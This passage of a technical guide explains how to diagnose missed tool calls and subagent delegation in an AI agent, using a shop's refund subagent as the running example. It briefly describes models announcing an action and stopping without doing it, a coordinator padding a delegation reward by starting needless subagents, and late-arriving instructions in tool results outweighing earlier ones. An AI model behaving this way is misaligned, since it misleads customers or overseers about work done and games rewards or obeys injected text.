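Some frameworks save space by leaving full definitions out of the input until the model searches for them. Claude Code does this with certain tools, which the agent must find with a tool called ToolSearch before it can use them. An expected call to such a tool then depends on three events:

$$P(\text{call}) = P(\text{search}) \, P(\text{found} \mid \text{search}) \, P(\text{call} \mid \text{found})$$

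If each of the three steps (searching for the tool, finding it and calling it) has a 90% chance of success, the model makes only about 73% of the expected calls. The log can show which step failed. If it contains no search, the model never looked for the tool. If the model searched but the results didn't include the tool, the remedy is a better query, index or description. The failure resembles an ordinary omission only if the tool's definition loaded and the model still didn't call it.

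Search is imperfect even with a modest number of tools. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), a search over 121 tools put the correct tool first 92.1% of the time. An agent that saw only the top result would therefore lack the right tool in about 8% of cases, however capable its model. Blankenstein and colleagues used a small model to filter out unsuitable tools. It almost never kept an unsuitable one, but it dropped about 11% of the suitable ones. Changing the query can improve the search. ToolDreamer, by Xu and colleagues, generates an ideal tool description and searches with that. This could help match "you took my money twice" with a tool that "issues refunds".

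A high success rate for the search step can be misleading when the shortlist is long. Suppose 4 of 58 tools suit a task and the search returns 20. A random selection of 20 would include at least one suitable tool with probability

$$1 - \frac{\binom{54}{20}}{\binom{58}{20}} \approx 0.83$$

A search that succeeded 90% of the time would be only slightly better than chance. If only one tool were suitable, the success rate by chance would be 34%, so 90% would be a good result.

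Skills have a similar weakness, because the agent usually has to decide to open them. In January 2026, Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested whether a coding agent would use a skill containing the framework's documentation. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that the agent did not open the skill in 56% of cases. Vercel also tried explicitly telling the agent to use the skill, and putting an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a file the agent receives on every turn.

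| Setup | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Skill available | 53% |
| Skill with an explicit instruction to use it | 79% |
| Documentation index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The instruction raised the rate at which the agent opened the skill to over 95%, so unopened skills can't explain most of the remaining gap between 79% and 100%. The order in which the agent worked was part of the problem. When told "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first and in one task missed a necessary change to the project's configuration. It did better when Vercel told it to explore the project before opening the skill.

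Besides always being present, the index had the advantage of an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model had learned in training. The agent still had to open individual files, but it no longer had to decide whether to open the skill. Vercel doesn't name the model or give the number of tasks, so the 56% rate can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. The result is still a good reason to check the log for whether an agent opened its skills. If the shop's rule for double charges is in a skill, the coordinator may answer without reading it.

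### Running the tests

The developer should change only one thing at a time and run each conversation in a fixed set, such as the shop's 200 conversations with 60 refund cases, several times before and after each change. The developer should count attempted calls in the raw output, so that calls lost in the parser are still included.

| Change | What it suggests if expected calls increase |
|---|---|
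| Rewrite only the refund subagent's description | The old wording was part of the cause. |
| Rotate the list so that each subagent comes first once | The subagent's position was part of the cause. |
| Remove one competing tool or third-party server | That tool was taking the calls, or the list was too long. |
| Replace the competing tool with an unrelated one of equal length | Similarity was the problem, and length was not. |
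| Load a deferred definition from the start | The search step was losing calls. |

Removing a tool also shortens the input, so the replacement test is necessary. If calls increase when the developer deletes a definition but not when they replace it with an unrelated one of equal length, length is the more likely cause. For the order test, Blankenstein and colleagues' rotation needs only 5 runs per conversation with five subagents, while trying every order would need 120.

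The developer can also replace the refund subagent's description with random text for one run. If recall stays the same, the coordinator wasn't relying on the description. It may be using the subagent's name or an instruction in the system prompt, and rewriting the description further is unlikely to help until the developer finds out which.

Measuring only recall would favor a description that makes the coordinator start the subagent in every conversation. In the earlier example, the coordinator started the refund subagent in 45 of the 60 refund cases and in 5 other conversations, for an $F_1$ of 0.82. Suppose a new description without exclusions raises these counts to 54 and 30. Recall rises from 75% to 90%, but precision falls from 90% to 64% and $F_1$ falls to 0.75. If adding "Don't use it for delivery times or opening hours" then cuts the unneeded calls to 6 without losing any of the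 54 correct ones, precision returns to 90% and $F_1$ rises to 0.90.

The developer should choose the wording using half of the conversations and test it on the other half. Otherwise, the description can easily fit the complaints in the test set but fail on next month's. If recall stays low on both halves however the developer changes the wording, order and competing tools, the coordinator may be following an instruction elsewhere in its prompt.

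## Testing the instructions for conflict, ambiguity and overload

An instruction to delegate can reach the model intact and still have no effect. Suppose the coordinator's system prompt contains these lines, along with forty others about tone, returns and opening hours:

> Answer every customer briefly and in a single reply.
>
> Suggest a solution to any billing problem.
>
> Send refund requests to the refund subagent when appropriate.

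Each line sounds reasonable, but together they give the coordinator several reasons to handle the double-charge complaint itself instead of delegating it. The subagent usually reports back in a later turn, so delegating makes it hard to finish in a single reply. "Suggest a solution" requires only text, so a written apology satisfies it. The third line may not apply, because the customer reported a problem but didn't request a refund. Even if it does, "when appropriate" leaves the decision to the model.

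### Instructions that oppose each other

Conflicts build up because different people write different parts of the input. When Anthropic read transcripts of its own use of Claude Code, it found single requests that contained contradictory directions from the system prompt, skills and the user, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to think more carefully. Anthropic has since removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Those tests might not reveal a change in how often the agent delegates.

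The conflicting instruction may also be one the developer didn't write. Claude Code's instruction that Opus 5 should not delegate unless asked isn't in any of the shop's files, so searching them won't find it.

Models seldom mention that their instructions conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on short tasks with instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as two different tools to call first. The tests kept the wording fixed and varied each instruction's position, the type of message that carried it and its label. Keyword searches found that at most 2.92% of the replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged.

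An instruction's position strongly affected whether the models followed it. The table shows how often they followed the first instruction, with the range across models in each family.

| Where the two instructions were | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| In two separate messages before the task | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| First in the system message, second in a later message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

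For gpt-oss, the "system message" here is the developer message, which OpenAI trained these models to rank above the user's. The Qwen models usually followed the later message instead. A team that switched its coordinator from gpt-oss to Qwen could therefore see it delegate less often, even with the same prompt.

These percentages leave out replies that followed neither instruction, which matters when investigating omitted calls. When Laddha and colleagues included replies in which the model took no action, the smaller gpt-oss model's figure fell from 63% to 35%.

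In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed a policy less often when the policy came first in the system message than when the same labelled text came first in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The chat templates also put the tool definitions in the system message, so moving the policy changed its position relative to them. The difference may therefore have little to do with the authority of system messages. Most of the instructions were single artificial lines, so the effects may differ in size in a long production prompt.

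Models followed the system prompt more often in *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), where a user asked the model to break an explicit rule. Compliance averaged 84.6% across 32 model configurations and was lowest for rules about which tools the model may call. Those rules forbid a tool that the user wants, so breaking them produces an unneeded call. The shop would face the reverse conflict if a customer wrote, "Just tell me now, and don't pass me on to anyone."

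*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user messages. Some favored the system message, others favored the user message, and for the rest the type of message made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user message, but its internal activity could be used to predict which message it would follow. Altering that activity raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. At least in this model, then, the ability to follow an instruction was sometimes present even when the model didn't follow it. The experiment covered only four conflicts about formatting, wording and style.

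### Unclear scope and literal reading

A model can also follow the wording of an instruction but miss its purpose. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that when a user asks Claude to "suggest some changes", it sometimes only makes suggestions, even if the user wanted it to edit the file. Claude makes the edit when asked to "Change this function to improve its performance". The shop's line about suggesting a solution has the same fault. Changing it to "Resolve billing problems, using the refund subagent for any refund" would fix it.

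Some recent models follow instructions more literally than earlier ones. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that nobody made, particularly at low effort. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-5.5 as literal and thorough. Such a model may apply "send refund requests to the refund subagent" only to customers who request a refund, so the instruction should name the same cases as the subagent's description.

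A better model can look worse because it follows instructions more literally. Anthropic describes code-review prompts that say "only report high-severity issues". Opus 4.8 may investigate the code as thoroughly as an earlier model and find the bugs, but leave out the ones it considers minor. Measured recall then falls even though the model has become better at finding bugs. The same could happen at the shop if its prompt said "only escalate serious cases" and the older model had never really followed that instruction. After an upgrade, the coordinator might start following it and stop delegating small refunds.

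Conditional instructions also cause trouble, because the model first has to decide whether they apply. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, collected prompts from 50 real agent applications and found that models did much worse on conditional instructions than on plain ones. They then took the conditional instructions that four models had failed and removed the condition, so that the instruction always applied. If the model now complied, it had misjudged the condition; otherwise, it had a more general problem following the instruction. More than 30% of the errors came from misjudged conditions.

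The shop can run the same test on its failed conversations by changing "If a customer has been charged twice, start the refund subagent" to "Start the refund subagent." If the coordinator then starts the subagent, it probably hadn't classified the customer's message as a report of a double charge. The unconditional version is only for diagnosis, because it would lower precision.

A colleague can catch many of these problems before any test. Anthropic recommends showing the prompt to someone with little context, and says that if it confuses them, it will confuse Claude too. The shop could give two employees the prompt and twenty customer messages and ask which ones the coordinator should delegate. Where they disagree, the instruction is ambiguous, and so is the list of expected calls used to measure recall.

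### Emphatic wording

Developers often respond to a missed call by writing the instruction in capitals. This can work on one model but cause unneeded calls on the next. Anthropic warns that prompts written to fix missed calls may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 call tools too often, because these models respond more strongly to the system prompt. It suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". Instructions such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" may also cause unneeded calls, and Anthropic recommends replacing them with a description of when the tool would help. It doesn't report how often the unneeded calls occur.

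Old instructions to check work can also cause unnecessary delegation. Anthropic advises removing lines such as "use a subagent to verify" from prompts for Opus 5, which already checks its own work.

Giving the reason for an instruction may work better than emphasizing it. Anthropic's example is a rule against ellipses, which works better when the prompt includes the reason: a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. The shop could write, "Only the refund subagent can issue refunds, so a customer who gets just an apology won't be paid." The coordinator can also use this reason to decide what to do in cases the prompt doesn't list.

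Emphasis is also a poor diagnostic test. If writing the instruction in capitals makes the model call the tool again, the developer learns that the model can follow the instruction, but not why it had failed to.

### How many instructions a model can follow

The best-known test of instruction load is IFScale, from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025). A model writes a business report that must include up to 500 specified words, and the test counts how many appear. At 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68%. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, from Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, repeated the test in 2026 and had to extend it because newer models scored 100% at 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in most tests up to 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words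 at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 followed all its instructions together less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. The instructions included writing exactly three paragraphs, avoiding a certain letter and limiting the length of every word. A program checked whether the models followed each one.

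The two results are compatible because Arize reports the share of instructions the model followed, while Vasileva's limits require it to follow all of them. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks about 50 and would fail her standard. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so a model that follows each of seven instructions 90% of the time would follow all seven only about $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of the time. Her instructions are also harder, because avoiding a letter affects every sentence, while including one more word has little effect on the rest of a report.

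*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested models on writing short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow, mostly about required and forbidden words. The table shows how often each model followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

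Of the coordinator's 43 lines of instructions, the shop mainly cares about the one on refunds. Sonnet 5 followed all 40 rules 24% of the time. If its failures were independent and equally likely for every rule, it would follow any one rule $0.24^{1/40} \approx 96.5\%$ of the time. A developer who read the 24% as the chance of a successful delegation would greatly overestimate the effect of load.

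The type of instruction matters too. Vasileva found that as she added more rules, compliance fell fastest for those that required the model to track something throughout the answer and barely fell for those that needed only a yes-or-no decision. Deciding whether to start the refund subagent resembles a yes-or-no decision, so if a coordinator with a dozen compatible instructions fails to start it, the number of instructions is probably not the cause.

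Qi and colleagues' results are less encouraging, though their models are from 2024 and early 2025. The prompts in their benchmark contained 11.9 requirements on average, and the best model followed all of them in only 27.2% of cases. Success rates for tool requirements were between 40% and 46%, and the main errors were using a forbidden tool and omitting a required one. Models that reasoned before answering omitted required tools more often, and the researchers suggest they may have relied on their own knowledge instead. These prompts resemble the shop's much more than a list of keywords does, but they also contain conflicts and conditions, so the number of requirements alone may not explain the low scores.

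Adding even a few instructions could make older models much less likely to follow a given one. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 kept to a maximum line length in 99% and 97% of programs when that was the only style rule, but in 20% and 2% when five other rules were present. Newer models may do better, but a developer should still test an instruction both alone and in its full prompt.

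A model given many instructions may also fail without dropping any particular one. In Arize's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused long word lists because certain combinations triggered a safety filter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes spent its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report. The stop reason can help identify both failures, and rewording the refund instruction wouldn't fix either.

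### Instructions that fade over a long conversation

The refund instruction may work on a customer's first message and fail on the thirtieth. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark in which models had to follow requirements on style, language or format over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last with one requirement, and by more than 38% with several. Changing a requirement mid-conversation restored accuracy to its initial level, but it then fell faster. A language model scored the answers, so some of the decline could come from scoring errors.

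Repeating the instructions helps. Kutomanov also describes a 2024 test with conversations of up to 20 turns, in which restating all the requirements at the end led models to follow 22.3 percentage points more of them. This suggests that much of the difficulty was finding requirements scattered through the conversation.

Anthropic says its recent models follow instructions much more consistently. It wrote that Opus 4.6 follows instructions through longer sessions without drifting, and that developers need to state them only once. In its guide to Opus 5, Anthropic says, without giving measurements, that instruction following and tool calling stay consistent throughout the model's context window of one million tokens. But it also recommends reinforcing a request for concise answers with a short reminder near the end of a long system prompt, which suggests that position can still matter.

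None of the tests above checked that statement on Opus 5. The nearest is Eliav's test, in which Sonnet 5 had to find facts in a long invented document. It answered nearly every question correctly up to about 64,000 tokens, but at 512,000 it got 67% to 87% right, depending on the document's format. In one format, many of its wrong answers were claims that the document didn't contain enough information. These results don't refute Anthropic's statement, because Sonnet 5 is a different model and finding a fact isn't the same as following an instruction. The shop can test the statement directly by taking a refund complaint that succeeds on turn 2 and sending it again on turn 40.

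A longer conversation also contains more examples of the coordinator's own behavior. If the coordinator has already answered three billing complaints itself, it may keep doing so. To separate this from the effect of length, the developer can replace those earlier exchanges with unrelated ones of about the same length. If the coordinator starts delegating again, the earlier exchanges were the cause. If it doesn't, length is the more likely cause, and the coordinator should delegate again in a fresh conversation with the same system prompt.

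### Removing the prompt piece by piece

The most informative test is to reduce the system prompt to one clear instruction, such as "When a customer reports a double charge, start the refund subagent," while keeping the tools, subagent descriptions, settings and customer messages unchanged. If the agent then makes the expected calls, something in the deleted text was preventing them. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) makes a similar comparison, testing each instruction with and without a contradictory one to measure how much the contradiction reduces compliance.

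Replacing the whole system prompt in Claude Code also removes the built-in line against delegating. Before concluding that the shop's own text caused the problem, the developer should add that line to the short prompt and test again.

Next, the developer restores the deleted text in halves. Suppose there are 60 conversations in which a customer reports a double charge, and the coordinator attempts to start the refund subagent in the following numbers of them (these figures are only an illustration):

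| System prompt | Attempted calls out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 45 |
| Refund instruction alone | 58 |
| Refund instruction and first half of the rest | 46 |
| Refund instruction and second half of the rest | 57 |

The cause is probably in the first half, so the developer divides that half again. With 42 other lines, about six rounds are enough to reach a single line, in this example "Answer every customer briefly and in a single reply." To confirm the cause, the developer does two more runs. Adding only that line to the short prompt should reduce the calls, and deleting only that line from the full prompt should restore them. The developer can then fix the prompt by adding an exception, such as "If a case needs the refund subagent, start it first, then tell the customer you are looking into it."

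Halving the prompt works less well when a combination of lines causes the failure. If the agent makes the calls with either half alone but not with the full prompt, either two lines from different halves together conflict with the instruction, or there are too many lines. To tell which, the developer can keep one half and replace the other with the same number of harmless instructions of similar difficulty. If the agent still doesn't make the calls, overload is the better explanation, and if it does, the original lines contained a conflict.

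Chance can also mislead the search, and an error in one round carries into later rounds. If the true call rate is 50%, twenty runs can easily give anything from 30% to 70%. When two halves differ only slightly, the developer needs more conversations or more repetitions before discarding either half.

A developer can move the instruction to test whether its position matters. Laddha and colleagues' results suggest trying it as the first line of the system prompt and again in a separate message after the opposing text, because models usually followed the earlier of two conflicting instructions within one message but often followed the later one when they were in separate messages. Sending the policy last raised the rate at which Qwen 3 followed it by 20 to 48 points, though the model then followed it more often than not in only 3 of the 10 configurations. A developer who permanently adopts a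 late position relies on a preference that also favors malicious instructions that arrive late, for example in a tool's result.

Finally, the developer can repeat the instruction after the customer's complaint, just before the model decides whether to make the call. If the model then makes the call, it can follow the instruction in that conversation. The original instruction may have lost influence as the conversation grew, or another instruction may have outweighed it, and repetition can overcome either problem. To distinguish these causes, the developer can delete the other instructions while keeping the conversation at its full length.

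| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| One restored line stops the calls, and deleting it from the full prompt brings them back | A conflict with that line |
| No particular line matters, but a similar number of harmless ones also stops the calls | Overload |
| Removing the condition or listing the cases brings the calls back | Ambiguity or a literal reading |
| Moving the instruction brings the calls back, and so does deleting an opposing line | A conflict that the model settles by position |
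| The calls return in a fresh conversation with the same prompt | Decay over the conversation, or a pattern in its history |
| The calls stay missing with one clear instruction, in a short conversation, placed next to the decision | An instruction-following limit, if the call is technically possible |

Overload is also a limit of the model, but it appears only at that prompt's size, and the shop can avoid it by shortening the prompt. The last row is stronger evidence that the model is at fault, because no competing text remains to explain the failure. The developer should still repeat the test with several wordings and complaints, since an instruction that seems clear to its author may be unclear to the model.

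## Judging whether the model chose not to call

If a coordinator is told to send refund requests to the refund subagent "when appropriate", it can answer a customer itself without disobeying the instruction. The model may rarely delegate by default, or it may have judged correctly that this case didn't need a subagent. The first case needs a more explicit instruction, while in the second, the developer's list of expected calls is wrong.

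### How the default changes between models

Anthropic changed Claude's default use of tools and subagents more than once during 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) said that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6, reasons more and starts fewer subagents. Opus 4.8 also starts few subagents and tends to favor reasoning over tool calls, according to Anthropic. Opus 5 and Fable 5 delegate more readily. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes Fable 5 as starting parallel subagents more readily than earlier models.

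| Model | Default | Anthropic's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Fewer tool calls and subagents than Opus 4.6 | Describe when and why to use a tool, and ask for parallel subagents explicitly |
| Opus 4.8 | Few subagents, and reasoning in preference to tool calls | Raise the effort setting, or explain when subagents are desirable |
| Opus 5 | More delegation than earlier models | Reserve subagents for large, independent tasks, or cap their number |
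| Fable 5 | More parallel subagents than earlier models | Use subagents frequently, with guidance on when to delegate |

Changing the model can therefore reduce delegation even if the prompt stays the same. If the shop had moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, its coordinator would probably have started the refund subagent less often, because "when appropriate" leaves the decision to the model's default behavior. Moving to Opus 5 might have restored those calls and added unneeded ones. Anthropic gives no rates for these changes, so the shop would have to measure them by running the same conversations on the old and new models.

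Advice for one model can also be wrong for another. Anthropic recommends using separate subagents to check Fable 5's work on long tasks, because they tend to do better than self-criticism, but advises against this for Opus 5. A team that used the same prompt for both models would get too little delegation from Fable 5 or too much from Opus 5.

Some omitted calls come from more specific habits. Fable 5 rarely calls a tool for sending messages to the user unless the system prompt tells it when to, even though the tool's definition describes its purpose. Late in a long session, it occasionally announces an action and ends its turn without making the call. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes a similar habit in the newer model on complex, unattended tasks. Part of Anthropic's remedy is to tell the model to check its last paragraph before stopping and do any work it promised there.

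That check would suit the shop, whose coordinator might otherwise write "I'll pass this to our refund team" and stop without doing so. The full remedy begins with a sentence telling the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. Anthropic reports that this sentence produces much of the effect, but it would be false in a live customer chat. The remedy can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

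For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also recommends letting the coordinator keep working while its subagents run, although the model still often waits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises that the latest version can orchestrate subagents on work that lasts for days. This describes what the model can do, so the shop shouldn't assume that it will delegate a short refund case without an instruction.

### Defaults that come from the software

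An agent's framework can cause behavior that looks like the model's default. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 hours to build a server for a large open model. When the subagents built into Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were enabled but not required, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol started one. GPT-6.1 Sol repeatedly reminded itself not to use subagents unless explicitly asked.

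Yet *Delegent* (2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol started subagents on 98% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding problems. The tasks were different, and the prompts or software versions may have been too, so we can't tell from the two results how readily the model delegates by itself. The reminder in the first experiment closely resembles the developer message that OpenAI suggests for restricting subagents. An instruction somewhere in Codex's input could explain the reminder. Claude Code similarly adds a line that can stop Opus 5 from delegating.

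The design of the delegation tool can also affect how early an agent delegates. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three coding agents, each running its own company's model. In runs that used subagents, Codex typically started its first one 4% of the way through, Claude Code at 22% and Kimi Code at 26%. Codex can start a subagent from a single assignment. Li and colleagues link the later starts of the other two to their having to prepare a script or a batch of assignments first. A developer who inspected only the first few minutes of a Claude Code run might wrongly conclude that it had failed to delegate.

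To tell whether the model's default behavior or the software is causing the missing calls, the developer can change only the model and keep the framework, prompt and tools fixed. The developer also needs to compare the rendered inputs, because a framework may add different instructions for each model. If the inputs match but the call rates differ, the likely cause is the model's default behavior. If an explicit rule such as "start the refund subagent for every reported double charge" then restores the calls, the model's ability to follow instructions is unlikely to be the problem.

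### Effort settings

The effort setting affects how much a model uses tools as well as how much it thinks. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 uses tools substantially more in search and coding at high or extra-high effort. At low effort, Fable 5.1 is less likely than Fable 5 to search and more likely to answer from memory. Anthropic's simplest fix is to raise the effort for only the affected turns. It also suggests telling the model that recognising a name is not a reason to skip a search.

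The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models, so an upgrade can change how much a model thinks even if the developer keeps the same setting. Defaults can change too. Claude Code moved its default for Opus 4.7 to extra-high effort and applied this automatically to users who had never chosen a level. In Anthropic's interface, thinking is off by default on Opus 4.8 and on for Opus 5. A developer who changes only the model's name may therefore also change its tendency to call tools, its effort and its thinking.

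The shop can test this by running its refund conversations repeatedly at several effort levels and counting attempted calls. A single run at each level can mislead. Zhou and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 once at each of five levels and scored its servers by simulated income per GPU-hour. The medium-effort server earned $11.07 and the high-effort one $7.31, although more effort should have helped if it had any effect. Differences in design and in how long each run kept working explain the order better than effort does.

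### How training can discourage delegation

A model learns part of its default behavior during reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes "serial collapse", in which a coordinator that could start subagents falls back to doing everything itself. Rewards from delegated work arrive late and are hard to interpret, since a task can succeed despite a subagent's mistakes or fail despite its good work. A coordinator that hasn't yet learned to divide tasks probably also earns more reward by working alone, so training can reinforce that habit before the coordinator learns to delegate well enough to be rewarded for it.

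Moonshot added two terms to the usual reward for completing the task:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

PARL stands for Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. The term $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of the final result, and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the coordinator for starting subagents. The coordinator could increase $r_{\text{parallel}}$ by starting many subagents for no purpose, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that by the end the reward depended only on $r_{\text{perf}}$. It trained the coordinator and kept the subagents' parameters fixed.

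Moonshot also limited the length of each attempt by its *critical steps*, which count only the slowest subagent in each parallel group:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the coordinator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$. Suppose a task needs three searches of 10 steps each. A coordinator working alone takes 30 steps. If it spends one step starting three subagents, one for each search, the total is $1 + 10 = 11$. If it divides the work poorly, giving one subagent 28 of the 30 steps and the others one each, the total is $1 + 28 = 29$, only one fewer than working alone.

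The training prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel, but they included tasks that one agent could hardly finish within its limits. The table compares the trained model's scores with and without subagents.

| Benchmark | Alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (broad web research) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

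On WideSearch, the version with subagents also reached the same quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. These comparisons measure what subagents added to the finished model, but not how much the reward contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) concludes that Moonshot has published too little detail for others to reproduce the method. On BrowseComp, a single agent that discards old history when its context fills up scored 74.9, which reduces the gain from subagents to 3.5 points. Much of the benefit on that benchmark may have come from keeping the context short.

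A model that delegates a lot doesn't necessarily delegate well. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but it gained no more speed than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

The PARL reward also concerns parallel work, which is different from handing a case to a specialist. The shop's coordinator has one refund to make and nothing to run in parallel with it. A model trained this way might start 20 subagents for a market survey and still answer the double-charge complaint itself.

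### Whether the model recognised the need

A model may omit a call because it doesn't recognise that it needs the tool, or because it recognises the need and still answers directly. Benchmarks of when to call tools, such as When2Call (2025), score the model's choice but don't measure whether it recognised the need. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* tried to separate the two causes by examining the internal activations of small open models.

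The researchers asked each model every question ten times without tools. If a model failed a question even once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it. The published counts give the following recall and precision for tool calls.

| Model | Arithmetic recall | Arithmetic precision | TruthfulQA recall | TruthfulQA precision |
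|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 34% | 40% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 56% | 43% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 47% | 26% | 36% |

Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often but the search tool too rarely, so describing a model as generally eager or reluctant to call tools can mislead. The shop should therefore measure its coordinator on refund cases, even if it already delegates other work reliably.

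The researchers then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict whether the model needed the tool. A second probe predicted whether the model would call it. In the two 8-billion-parameter models that they traced case by case, most mismatches occurred where the first probe correctly predicted whether the tool was needed but the model did the opposite. The probe's prediction was often confident in these cases.

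Using the first probe to force or block calls on new questions reduced mismatches from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA. The activations therefore contained useful information that the models' ordinary decisions didn't reflect.

This is weaker evidence that the models "knew" they needed a tool. A long multiplication is usually harder than a short one, so a probe could predict whether a tool was needed from the length of the problem, without detecting any judgment by the model. That could also explain why the probe did worse on TruthfulQA, where a question's wording gives little clue to its difficulty.

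*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a stronger signal across six models. Its probes scored a request that needed a tool higher than one that didn't 89% to 96% of the time. When Llama-3.1-8B had to reason before acting, its tool-calling performance fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, but the probe still ranked such pairs correctly over 90% of the time. At least for that model, the failure to call wasn't due to missing information about whether a tool was needed.

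*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) proposes that the agent's surrounding prompt sets up a tendency to call, which the meaning of the user's request then suppresses. If the same happens in the shop's coordinator, a complaint that reads like a question may suppress delegation even though the instructions favor it.

Developers usually can't inspect a hosted model's activations, but they can ask the model in a separate conversation whether each message needs the refund subagent. Suppose the model answers yes for 58 of 60 refund cases but delegates only 45 of the 60 in normal use. It can evidently recognise most of the cases it misses. Its answers don't prove that it recognised them while replying to customers, because a direct question draws attention to the decision. They do suggest a fix in which the model first classifies each message and ordinary code then starts the subagent.

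### When delegation is worth its cost

An omitted call is a mistake only if the call would have been worth making. Delegation pays when

$$(p_{\text{sub}} - p_{\text{alone}})\,V > C$$

where $p_{\text{sub}}$ and $p_{\text{alone}}$ are the chances of success with and without the subagent, $V$ is the value of success, and $C$ is the extra cost in fees and delay. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

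| Customer's message | Success alone | Success with subagent | Value | Expected gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You charged me twice." | 10% | 92% | €12 | €9.84 | €0.15 |
| "Has my refund gone through?" | 95% | 97% | €4 | €0.08 | €0.15 |

The coordinator should delegate the first message. It can't issue refunds, so it succeeds alone only when the payment system has already reversed the charge. It should answer the second message itself, even though the subagent would do slightly better.

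The rule can also change which prompt is best. In the earlier example, adding "always delegate" raised correct delegations from 45 to 60 and unneeded ones from 5 to 140. If every refund case resembles the first row, each correct delegation is worth €9.84 − €0.15 = €9.69. Over the 200 conversations, the original prompt is then worth about €435 and "always delegate" about €560, despite its much lower $F_1$.

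That result depends on unneeded delegations being cheap. The 15 extra correct calls add about €145 and come with 135 extra unneeded ones, so "always delegate" loses its advantage once an unneeded call costs more than about €1.08. An unneeded call might cost the shop more than that if it makes a customer wait a minute to learn the opening hours, or if the subagent issues a refund the customer wasn't owed.

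When the subagent runs on a cheaper model, $C$ can be negative, and delegation may pay even if quality falls slightly. *Partial Routing* (2026) scores each type of subtask $k$ as

$$D_k = \delta\,\text{Sav}_k - (1-\delta)\,\text{Risk}_k$$

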